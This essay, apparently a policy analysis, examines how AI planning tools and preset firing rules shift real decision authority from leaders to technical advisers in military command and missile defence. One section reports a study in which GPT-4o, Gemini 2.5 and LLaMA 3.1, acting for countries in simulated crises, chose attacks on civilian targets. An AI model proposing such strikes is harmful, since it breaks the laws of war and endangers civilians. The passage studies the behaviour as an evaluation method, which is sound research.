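The article gives an example in which such an omission would matter. Intelligence officers have found an enemy commander in a crowded area, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A program that ranked targets by military value and legal risk might put this man near the top, because nobody had designed it to take the talks into account.

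Volume makes such omissions harder to catch. The article cites a widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, which it calculates leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That would be right if one person made the decisions one after another. Several teams working at once would have longer for each, though perhaps still not long enough to ask what the list left out. The problem is greater for a president considering retaliation, who chooses largely from options that staff have prepared, than for an interceptor crew, whose options are mostly to fire, wait or change the number of interceptors.

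Someone also has to explain what the system's output means. Suppose a console shows a 7 per cent chance that an object is a missile, and the firing threshold is 1 per cent. An adviser can truthfully tell the leader either that the object is almost certainly harmless or that the probability is seven times the firing threshold. A leader who hears both descriptions can weigh them, but a leader who hears only one will probably follow it.

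Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that software can be clear to a specialist and opaque to a user who lacks the training to question it. Even specialists may fall behind if engineers retrain a model every few weeks, since a full review can take longer than that. Many users also prefer simplicity, and those who want only the gist depend heavily on whoever provides it. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning tools from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer but more complex method.

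Wood and Rebera think that users can often manage without fully understanding the system. In their example, security software flags a man as a threat, and a human reviewer sees on the video that he is unarmed. The reviewer can correct the mistake without knowing how neural networks work. This is a good answer when the user has separate evidence, as the reviewer does. A missile-defence crew has less, because it cannot look at the incoming object and knows it mainly through radar data that the same software has processed. The crew can ask the radar operators what they see, if time allows.

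### Secrets that others cannot check

Secrecy protects all of these choices from challenge. Deeks argues that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a security agency's algorithms, especially when a contractor trained them. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, also does not cover contractors. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) infers from Deeks's book that members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a failed weapon had, or whether officials used AI to write a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

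This can happen without anyone deliberately hiding anything. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and so misinformed the court that supervised them. Some of the secrecy is also justified, because an enemy who knew the firing threshold could design a missile to look just harmless enough to stay below it. The engineers who chose the threshold might be happy to defend it in public, but security rules would stop them. Deeks adds that when even fewer officials than usual can assess a system, they may fall into groupthink about whether to use it.

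Barraclough described much the same situation in 1961, writing that the great decisions stay with a few people either because security requires it or because the science is too "abstruse" for anyone else. Wood and Rebera argue that large machine-learning models can be opaque to the experts who develop them as well as to their users. This partly undercuts the fear that technical advisers will come to decide, since engineers who cannot predict what their model will do influence the result without controlling it. The point applies mainly to software that learns from data, because an engineer can read a hand-written program, including much of the older fire-control software, and work out what it will do.

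### How much control the adviser gains

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their economic model of this kind of dependence, a leader has formal authority and a subordinate, here the technical adviser, can only make proposals. Each tries to find out which plan is best. The leader succeeds with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*.

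If the leader is informed, she picks the plan she prefers. If only the adviser is informed, she approves the adviser's proposal, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing and cannot find a better one herself. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The adviser therefore has real authority in the second case, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the adviser is informed 90 per cent of the time, so *e* = 0.9. If the leader is informed 60 per cent of the time, the adviser's real authority is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If a shorter deadline or a more complicated system means the leader is informed only 5 per cent of the time, the adviser's real authority rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The adviser now effectively decides in 85.5 per cent of cases instead of 36 per cent, although the leader has kept every formal power and the adviser knows no more than before.

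Whether the change harms the leader depends on how often the adviser prefers the plan the leader would have chosen. The table shows the probability that the leader ends up with the plan she wants.

| How often the adviser and the leader want the same plan | Leader informed 60% of the time | Leader informed 5% of the time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.96 | 0.905 | 0.055 |
| Half the time | 0.78 | 0.4775 | 0.3025 |
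| Never | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

When the leader and the adviser always agree, the leader loses only 0.055, because it is now more common for neither of them to be informed. In the other two rows, the rest of the loss comes from the adviser choosing plans that the leader would have rejected. The shift of control to the adviser therefore harms the leader only to the extent that their aims differ.

Engineers and leaders probably share many aims, since both want to stop missiles and spare airliners, but they can weigh those aims differently. An engineer who expects to be blamed for a missed missile, and who will never have to answer to a foreign government for a destroyed spacecraft, might prefer a threshold of 1 per cent where the President would have chosen 10.

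Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the factors that affect a subordinate's real authority, and missile defence involves both. In a passage that Scarelli quotes in lecture slides, they call the effect of overload on the leader ambiguous, because subordinates show more initiative when the leader interferes less. If the adviser in the example responded by becoming informed every time, a leader who shared his aims would always get the plan she wanted, which is slightly better than before. A leader who agreed with him only half the time would still be much worse off, at 0.525 instead of 0.78.

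Aghion and Tirole wrote about organisations in general, so applying their model to AI in military command is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. In the model, doing nothing is tolerable when nobody is informed, but under missile attack it could mean losing a city. Opaque software could also leave the adviser poorly informed. If *E* is 0.05 and *e* is only 0.3, the adviser's real authority is 0.285, and in about two-thirds of cases neither person knows which plan is best.

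A president may know almost nothing about a particular object on the radar but still have understood the firing rule well when she signed it months earlier. Those who trust preset rules and those who fear technical advisers disagree largely about how well informed the leader is when she signs.

### Leaders have always relied on experts

Leaders have long depended on experts, and critics of the argument ask what AI changes. Churchill relied on Lindemann, and Ronald Reagan relied on a few scientists and aides when he proposed a missile shield in 1983. A president also cannot check a codebreaker's mathematics. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* describes a September 2025 panel at which the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence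 agencies already use.

Much of what Deeks fears was already true of older technology, but software does change when the expert exercises influence. Lindemann had to persuade Churchill, who could have called in Tizard the next day to hear the other side. An engineer who sets a threshold affects every later engagement without having to persuade anyone again, perhaps long after leaving the job. A leader who wants a second opinion has to ask for it before the attack.

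Software can also make experts easier to hold to account. Investigators can read a threshold and rerun the program with the same data, but they cannot repeat a private conversation between Churchill and Lindemann. This advantage shrinks when nobody can trace how the software reached its result. The War on the Rocks article cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, in which reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If an AI system had nominated the target in a way nobody could trace, the reviewers would have had much less evidence. Readable preset rules may therefore leave experts more accountable than Lindemann was, while large learned models may leave them less so.

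### Technical staff disagree with one another

The term "technical advisers" covers people who often want different things. Tizard and Lindemann disagreed even though both were scientists. A contractor wants to sell its product, the Missile Defense Agency wants the tests to succeed, and Northern Command needs something that works in a war. Their disagreements can inform a leader who hears them, which is one reason people propose rival advisers as a safeguard.

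Many of these people also have less power than the argument suggests. Müller and colleagues observe that political and military leaders can overrule integrators, and can fire those who are outside consultants. They give an example of politicians overriding experts, in which Congress bought Abrams tanks when the Army would have preferred other equipment.

AI could even strengthen the leader. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the panel on Deeks's book that a president could use it to monitor whether workers across the executive branch comply with his priorities. The president could also act faster than Congress or the courts could respond. Lederman said that under the Trump administration intelligence officials must "give the president the intel he wants or be fired", which suggests that they are not a ruling elite.

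These objections are a strong argument against the idea that a small group knowingly runs missile defence, but they do less to show that the leader is in charge. One engineer may set a sensor threshold, a planner may set the number of interceptors per missile, and a contractor may design the warning on the screen. Together they can decide most of what happens in an attack, although none of them chose the overall result and some have never met.

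The power to dismiss people has a similar limit. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, it may bring the adviser's aims closer to the leader's, but it does not make the leader better informed. A president who can dismiss any engineer on the programme still has to ask one of them whether the threshold is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The power can even leave the leader less informed if staff become afraid to report problems, and Müller and colleagues warn that differences in rank can silence the integrators who most need to speak up.

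## The case that AI widens the advice leaders receive

The argument that technical advisers end up making the decisions depends on a leader learning about a system or a crisis only through the people around her. Supporters of AI advice reply that she could also question software, and so get an explanation, a rejected plan or an objection without waiting for a subordinate to bring it.

This matters most for the decision to go to war, which a few political leaders usually make. They depend on senior commanders to tell them what the enemy can do, which operations are possible and what would probably follow, and the commanders depend on their staffs for much of this. Each level shortens what it passes up, so a president who reads a one-page summary cannot tell what was cut from the twenty pages behind it.

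### Asking the system directly

Suppose staff officers bring the President three ways of responding to an attack on an American base. If she can question the planning software and the intelligence behind it, she can ask which other plans the staff considered, why they dropped them, and how each plan would hold up if the enemy did something unexpected. She may still choose one of the three, but the staff no longer decide which plans she can discuss.

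Software that answers a leader's questions makes the leader better informed, which in Aghion and Tirole's model reduces the adviser's real authority. This holds only if the answers are right, because a president who reads a fluent but mistaken answer will wrongly feel informed.

By questioning a program directly, the President could also hear objections that her staff are afraid to raise. Few officers want to criticise a plan she already likes, since doing so could harm their careers. She can ask the program for the case against her plan in private, before she has committed herself in front of colleagues. This protection is only partial, because officials could still adjust or replace a program whose answers she disliked.

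*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists red-teaming, which means attacking a plan to find its faults, among the military uses of AI that officials and companies had proposed by then. It also describes a research programme, run by an agency that serves American intelligence, for software that challenges analysts' conclusions. The Air Force now plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the tools for exploring American plans "apply equally well on the 'red' side" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood added that adversaries may think differently from Americans. If Americans build an AI to imitate a Chinese commander, it might raise only the objections Americans would expect.

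Speed also gives commanders more options. U.S. Army planning guidance lets a commander who is very short of time have the staff develop a single plan, chosen largely on experience. If software can draft ten plans in seconds, the commander has less reason to settle for one. The same guidance warns that tired commanders start to leave out important instructions as an operation goes on, and a program could check for such gaps at any hour.

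A second opinion is most useful when it is wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose the staff are wrong about a yes-or-no question, such as whether an enemy runway is usable, 20 per cent of the time, and the program is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2 per cent of cases. They disagree in 26 per cent, and each disagreement gives the leader a reason to look again. But if the staff wrote their answer with the program's help, the two will nearly always agree, and asking the program adds almost nothing.

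### Questions that software answers badly

Much of what a leader wants to know before a war is how people will act. Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few combat models that go beyond physics. They add that more data cannot remove some uncertainty, such as which move an opponent will make in rock, paper, scissors. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn patterns from past text and use them to produce plausible new text. A chatbot's persuasive account of how an enemy government would respond to a strike is therefore a plausible story, with no record of successful forecasts to support it.

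The advice a leader gets from software also depends on what she asks. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. Croesus hadn't asked which empire the oracle meant. A president can ask software that kind of follow-up question, but she has to think of it, and experienced staff are often the people who do.

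Some planning tools narrow a leader's options. One suggested use of AI is to score many plans so that a busy staff need develop only the best few, which saves time but recreates the triage trap. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* says that such tools can assess a broader range of scenarios in less time, but that a badly integrated one may reduce the variety of options commanders consider. A leader gets the wider view only if she can see which plans the software ranked low and why.

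### The Air Force experiments

The United States Air Force has tested whether software can write usable military plans. Its DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) gives software teams two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's work. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The first sprint was in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast in that sprint without adding mistakes. In 2026 it ran MASH, which linked several tools.

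| Experiment | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people, by the official account |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons to them and draft plans | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account | Analysis still under way when the Air Force described the test |

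The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is over 300 solutions per problem, far more than any commander could read, so a person or another program would have to discard nearly all of them. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He gave examples of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of a press release from a few days earlier.

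Subtle errors make it harder for a leader to do without her staff. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of ten plans contains three bad ones on average. Even at 97 per cent, about a quarter of such lists contain at least one bad plan, if the errors are independent. A president is unlikely to notice that a plan relies on a sensor that cannot see through cloud, so someone with the right training has to check the list first.

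DASH 3 produced the most striking result. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, built tools that drafted plans for American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. The table's figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. They show the share of plans judged "viable and tactically valid", which means roughly that the plan could work with the fuel and forces available. A plan can pass that test and still be a political disaster, like the lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire.

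Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under severe time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan for other kinds of forces too, and one had only two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, much of which they forgot or misremembered under pressure. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably do better than 48 per cent. But a president's worst crisis may well be unfamiliar and rushed, so the conditions were fair in some respects.

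The comparison is also between the best of seven tools and human planners in general, so part of that tool's lead may be due to luck or to a scenario that suited it. Henley gives no figures for the other tools, for the best human team, or for plans that people made with a tool's help, which is the arrangement the Air Force says it wants. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good starting point.

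The winning company's developers had also prepared its data carefully, standardising every spreadsheet and converting the written briefing into a form the software could use. A leader who puts questions directly to such software still relies on developers like these as technical advisers, although she may never meet them.

The Air Force measured the results itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators in DASH 2 and was a partner in DASH 3, and Ohlund's team, which is developing the wider command system, led both. The figures may still be right, but nobody outside the programme has reproduced them. Breaking Defense also reports that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use and that drafting a plan is one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

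The 2026 experiments joined more of those steps. In MASH, software from different companies passed results along a chain, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* explains. Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous results and pointed to much faster decisions. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) says the reason for the experiment was the need to decide faster than any adversary. In another DASH in July 2026, teams built tools that recommended actions against targets and drafted plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the exercise. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the data supported the operators' favourable view, but does not give the speeds or the share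 of plans that were usable.

All of these tools were built for staff. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the aim was to give commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". Commanders may get more and better options this way, but other people still prepare them. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI can produce more options, but they do not show whether a leader who questions the software herself would decide any better.

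### Language models in a simulated war

A language model can propose an unlawful attack as readily as a clever manoeuvre. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this by having publicly available versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for countries in 90 multi-turn simulated crises across three regions of the world. Drinkall recorded which targets the models chose and scored the civilian harm each strike would cause.

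All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule in the laws of war that forces must distinguish civilian from military targets. The rate of such breaches ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Fiercer fighting in the later turns may explain part of this, but the increase would still matter to a leader who consulted a model throughout a long crisis.

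Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A president who asks a military chatbot for options is unlikely to know that another model would have proposed a quarter as many attacks on civilian targets. The official who bought the software made that choice, perhaps based on price or security, much as an engineer may when setting a firing threshold.

The benchmark is a limited test of advice. The models chose actions themselves, whereas a lawyer and a commander would normally review an adviser's proposal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies a separate question, how far people rely on a machine's recommendations, by comparing the United States Military Academy with the general public. Drinkall compared the models with one another, so the results cannot show whether human planners under the same pressure would have done better. Drinkall also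 does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

The models are also old. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 came out in 2024, and all three companies have since released successors. The Pentagon was already trying language models in simulated conflicts in 2023, and results from that generation are now mainly of historical interest. A newer model may break the rules less often, or break them in ways that are harder to notice. Drinkall's method is still useful to a buyer today, because a military could run the same simulations on each new model before letting commanders use it.

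### Many advisers, one model

The main objection to the case for AI advice is that a leader's advisers may all consult the same software. She would then take agreement among a general, an intelligence chief and a diplomat as a sign that they were right, even though all three had started from one model's draft. Critics call this an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy.

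In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that armed forces need to recognise deception and surprise. An enemy who learned to fool one widely used model could fool every headquarters that relied on it. They add that officers develop judgement by practising it, so a generation that relied on the same tools might lose the ability to notice a shared mistake.

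They offer this in their introduction as an argument about how command works, and give no data on whether commanders' advice has become more alike. The figures they cite early on are about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. They write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are demonstrably incorrect. If that is right, it supports one step of the argument, since advisers who copy a shared model will also copy its errors. It doesn't measure how often different advisers reach the same answer, or how varied their advice was before they used AI.

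Federal News Network's *What happens when everyone in government uses AI the same way?* (2026) makes a similar case about civilian agencies. It argues that generative AI pulls memos and policy options "toward a statistical center" and that overworked staff have little reason to resist. This is also commentary, with no measurements.

The conditions for a monoculture exist. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes another system, Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence continuously and turn it into options for commanders within seconds. But a shared platform can offer several models, and users can ask them different things. Drinkall's results show both variation and similarity between models, since the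 three models differed greatly in how often they chose civilian targets, but all of them did so.

The dispute depends on whether advisers who use AI still make independent errors. Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the leader follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose all five copy a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each adviser is wrong half as often as before, but the leader is now wrong 10 per cent of the time. Because the advisers always agree, she also loses disagreement as a warning of error. All five are wrong together on one question in ten, compared with about one in 3,000 when their errors were independent.

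But human advisers are never fully independent. They attend the same academies, read the same intelligence reports and sometimes fall into groupthink. If the five advisers share one opinion half the time and think independently the other half, their majority is wrong in about 12.9 per cent of cases, which is worse than the model. So a shared model does harm where advisers previously thought for themselves, but may help where they already thought alike. Researchers could test this by comparing the advice that separate staffs give on the same problem with and without a common tool.

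The effect on advice also depends on what happens to the staff. War on the Rocks argues that AI could allow smaller headquarters, which are harder for an enemy to find, but warns that removing too many people creates single points of failure. The article proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and answers for it. Adding a program to a full staff gives the leader another source of advice, but using it to replace five analysts who used to disagree may leave the leader with fewer views, even though the list of options is longer.

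### Hours, days and seconds

AI advice is most useful when a leader has hours or days to decide. A president deciding whether to answer an attack on a base can question the software, discuss its answers with her staff and use a second model to look for flaws. There is also time to catch any facts the software has invented. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* draws a related distinction between systems close to the fighting, which work under tight time limits, and those at the highest level of command, where finding patterns matters more than speed.

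With only seconds to respond, a leader cannot consult anyone. The best DASH tools needed a few seconds to produce a list of options, but a person still had to read it, and an operator with eight seconds to respond can hardly compare ten plans. Adding a second AI system to the console would not help much. If the two systems gave different advice, the operator would have no time to find out which was right, so engineers would have to add a rule in advance for which one to follow.

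A leader could still use AI advice on fast decisions by asking for it before an attack, while she is deciding which rules to sign. She could have software search for cases in which a proposed firing rule would destroy a crewed spacecraft, or replay the drone attack on Tower 22 under several versions of the rule. She could ask what would change if the threshold rose from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and ask engineers from rival companies the same question. This would take weeks, and someone would still have to confirm that the simulation matches the software in the field. But she would understand the rule better while she could still change it.

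## How much time there is, and whether a leader can decide in advance

Studying a firing rule for weeks before signing it makes most sense if an attack will leave no time to think. Supporters of automation believe there will be no time, and some speak of milliseconds. The time available depends on the type of missile, the part of its flight in which the defence tries to hit it, and how many interceptors the government is willing to buy.

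*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, examines whether the United States could stop missiles from North Korea and gives some of the most detailed public figures on flight times. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

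The first two rows of the table use the study's figures for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 missiles. The last two rows are rough estimates based on assumptions explained below.

| Target | Time available | Detecting and tracking | Interceptor's flight | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel missile in its boost phase | 260 seconds | 65 seconds | 195 seconds | None, unless the interceptor starts closer |
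| Solid-fuel missile in its boost phase | 145 seconds | 45 seconds | 100 seconds | None, unless the interceptor starts closer |
| Warhead coasting through space | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rocket fired from 10 km away | 45 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |

### What a pause costs in the boost phase

Sensors detect the Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch. The defence then needs 20 seconds of tracking to produce a firing solution, a prediction good enough to aim an interceptor. After about 260 seconds the missile may be going fast enough to carry its warhead to an American city, so a later hit would do little good. The solid-fuel missile burns out sooner, which shortens every step.

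Lamb and colleagues assume that the interceptor leaves as soon as a firing solution exists, "with no decision time", but they also calculate the effect of a delay. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision shortens the distance from which a fast interceptor can reach the liquid-fuel missile by about 120 km, and the solid-fuel one by about 135 km. Each second of delay therefore shortens the distance by about four kilometres. A person's reaction time of a fifth of a second would shorten it by less than one kilometre, and eight seconds at a console would shorten it by about 35. So even in the boost phase nobody needs to decide within milliseconds, though a minute would usually be too long.

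Geography determines how much those kilometres matter. If North Korea's defences reach only 100 km out to sea, a fast interceptor could stop a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston from a strip of water off the east coast, and a pause would shrink that strip. Even without a pause, an interceptor fired from any safe position at sea would arrive too late to stop a Hwasong-18 launched towards Boston from the north-west or north-centre of the country, so taking people out of the decision would not help in that case.

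Interceptors in orbit can pass over North Korea, so a delay in firing mainly makes the defence more expensive rather than limiting where interceptors can be placed. On the simple assumption that an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, spending 30 of the 100 available seconds on a decision cuts its reach to 70 per cent. The area it covers falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so the defence needs about twice as many interceptors. Against the liquid-fuel missile, it needs about 40 per cent more. This ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, so it probably understates how many more are needed. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* also treats delay as a design choice. It estimates how many launch sites on the ground would cover Iran at different interceptor speeds and "commit times", when the defence commits itself to firing.

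A leader can also gain time by defending less. Against a Hwasong-15 heading for Los Angeles, the defence has until 285 seconds after launch if it gives up protecting Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The extra 25 seconds could allow a wider choice of interceptor positions or a human check. Someone has to make that political choice years before an attack, when the government designs the system.

Faster computing doesn't require people to decide faster. Of the 65 seconds before a firing solution exists, 45 pass before the sensors detect anything, and better software alone cannot shorten that wait. It might shorten the other 20 seconds. Lamb and colleagues say machine learning and better sensors may help, though nobody has yet quantified by how much. If software cut tracking by ten seconds, planners could use the time to extend the interceptor's reach or to give a person longer to decide. Those ten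 seconds would matter either way, because a 2012 National Academies study found that often as little as a minute passes between detection and the end of the boost phase.

### Coasting warheads and short-range rockets

Today's American homeland defence attacks warheads in space and has far more time. The table's assumed times are 25 minutes for the warhead to coast, five for radars to build a good track and ten for the interceptor to fly. The last two are round numbers for illustration. That leaves ten minutes, which is plenty for a crew to ask Northern Command for permission. But if the commander wants to see whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second, the second flight takes up those ten minutes, and any time spent deliberating reduces the chance of another shot.

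School physics gives an estimate for short-range rockets. Without air resistance, an object launched at 45 degrees lands at a distance *R* after a time

T = √(2R/g)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A rocket fired from 10 km away lands after about 45 seconds, and one fired from 4 km after about 29. If tracking takes ten seconds and the interceptor flies for fifteen, the crew has 20 seconds to decide in the first case and four in the second. Real rockets burn fuel for part of the flight and meet air resistance, so these are only approximate.

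Four seconds is too short for a useful human check, but the decision is simpler. The interceptor flies over or near the defender's own territory, and the main question is whether the rocket will land somewhere that matters. A leader can set a rule for that in advance much more easily than she can set one for when to fire over another country at something that may be carrying a satellite.

### When speed is a choice

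We can tell whether physics forces a fast decision or commanders choose one by asking what would happen if they waited another minute. In the boost phase, waiting would shorten an interceptor's reach by about 240 km and usually prevent the interception. Before an attack on a bridge or a barracks, it usually makes no physical difference, because the target will still be there. Mobile missile launchers fall in between, since their crews may fire and drive away within minutes.

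Commanders have reason to hurry even against fixed targets, because a force that picks targets faster can destroy more of them before the enemy disperses. The Air Force gave a similar reason for its planning experiments. But this advantage depends on what the other side does, and a leader can weigh it against the mistakes that haste causes. The pace of the strikes in the 2026 war with Iran probably had more to do with such a choice than with any missile's flight time. The boost-phase figures are therefore a poor argument for leaving target lists to software.

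### What Eisenhower decided in advance

American presidents have already signed rules for weapons that might have to be used before the president could be consulted. In the 1950s American planners feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, and ordinary anti-aircraft weapons were not accurate enough to stop them reliably. Small nuclear warheads would make up for poor aim with a larger blast, but at the time any use of an atomic weapon required the president's explicit permission.

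A panel of scientists and engineers led by MIT president James Killian thought President Eisenhower might not be able to approve the use of atomic weapons in time. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) quotes the panel's 1955 request for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". (The Archive is a research group that publishes declassified documents.) The panel also argued that these weapons would do little harm on the ground because they were small and would explode high up. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert the previous June had shown possible "serious delays" in authorising the transfer of atomic weapons to the military, even though there was no attack to disrupt the process.

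Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, wrote in a 1958 analysis, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, that it covered defence against air attack over the United States, its territories and the coastal zones where aircraft had to identify themselves. Eisenhower could decide in advance which kind of weapon commanders could use, for what purpose and where, but not whether a particular aircraft was hostile.

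The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* notes that commanders put the president's permission into effect through separate interception procedures dated December 1956. Much therefore depended on the instructions those procedures gave crews for recognising an enemy. NORAD kept parts of its history of the rules of engagement from that period secret until 2005, so until then outsiders could not fully compare the president's permission with the rules that crews followed.

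Earle Partridge, the general in charge of continental air defence, spoke openly about the arrangement. He told a magazine in September 1957 that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", though he added that he would probably be on the phone to people when it went off. The authorisation was supposed to be secret, and when The New York Times repeated the story a year later, the deputy defence secretary demanded an explanation. According to the National Security Archive, he learned that the Pentagon had approved the interview. It had later sent an order to stop discussing the subject, but the order was so broad that Partridge was unsure whether it applied to him. A general might also misread an order about when to use a nuclear weapon.

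Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation in May 1957. It covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. This one could not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions and he had approved them, which took until late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the record of a meeting in which he said that delegating the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He later asked a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

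The slow drafting was useful because it exposed problems that nobody could have settled during an attack. The 1958 draft defined an attack as a major assault that threatened the country or its main forces, but its examples included a single submarine trying to enter a large port. It allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified attacking aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country. He also saw that permission to strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory could, with long-range weapons, amount to permission to retaliate. The best argument for preset rules is that they allow time for this kind of review.

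But few people were allowed to look for them. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The instructions also left the commander to judge when he could act alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed this when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president. A draft reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) required him to report to the president immediately after using the weapons. The president could then hold him responsible, but it would be too late to prevent the explosion. No commander ever used the authority, so Eisenhower never found out whether his generals understood it as he did.

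Presidents kept more control where a mistake could do more harm. In a 1964 summary described by the National Security Archive, McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote that commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers, without consulting the president. After an attack on American forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him first. Golden Dome's planners could similarly vary the level of automation between layers.

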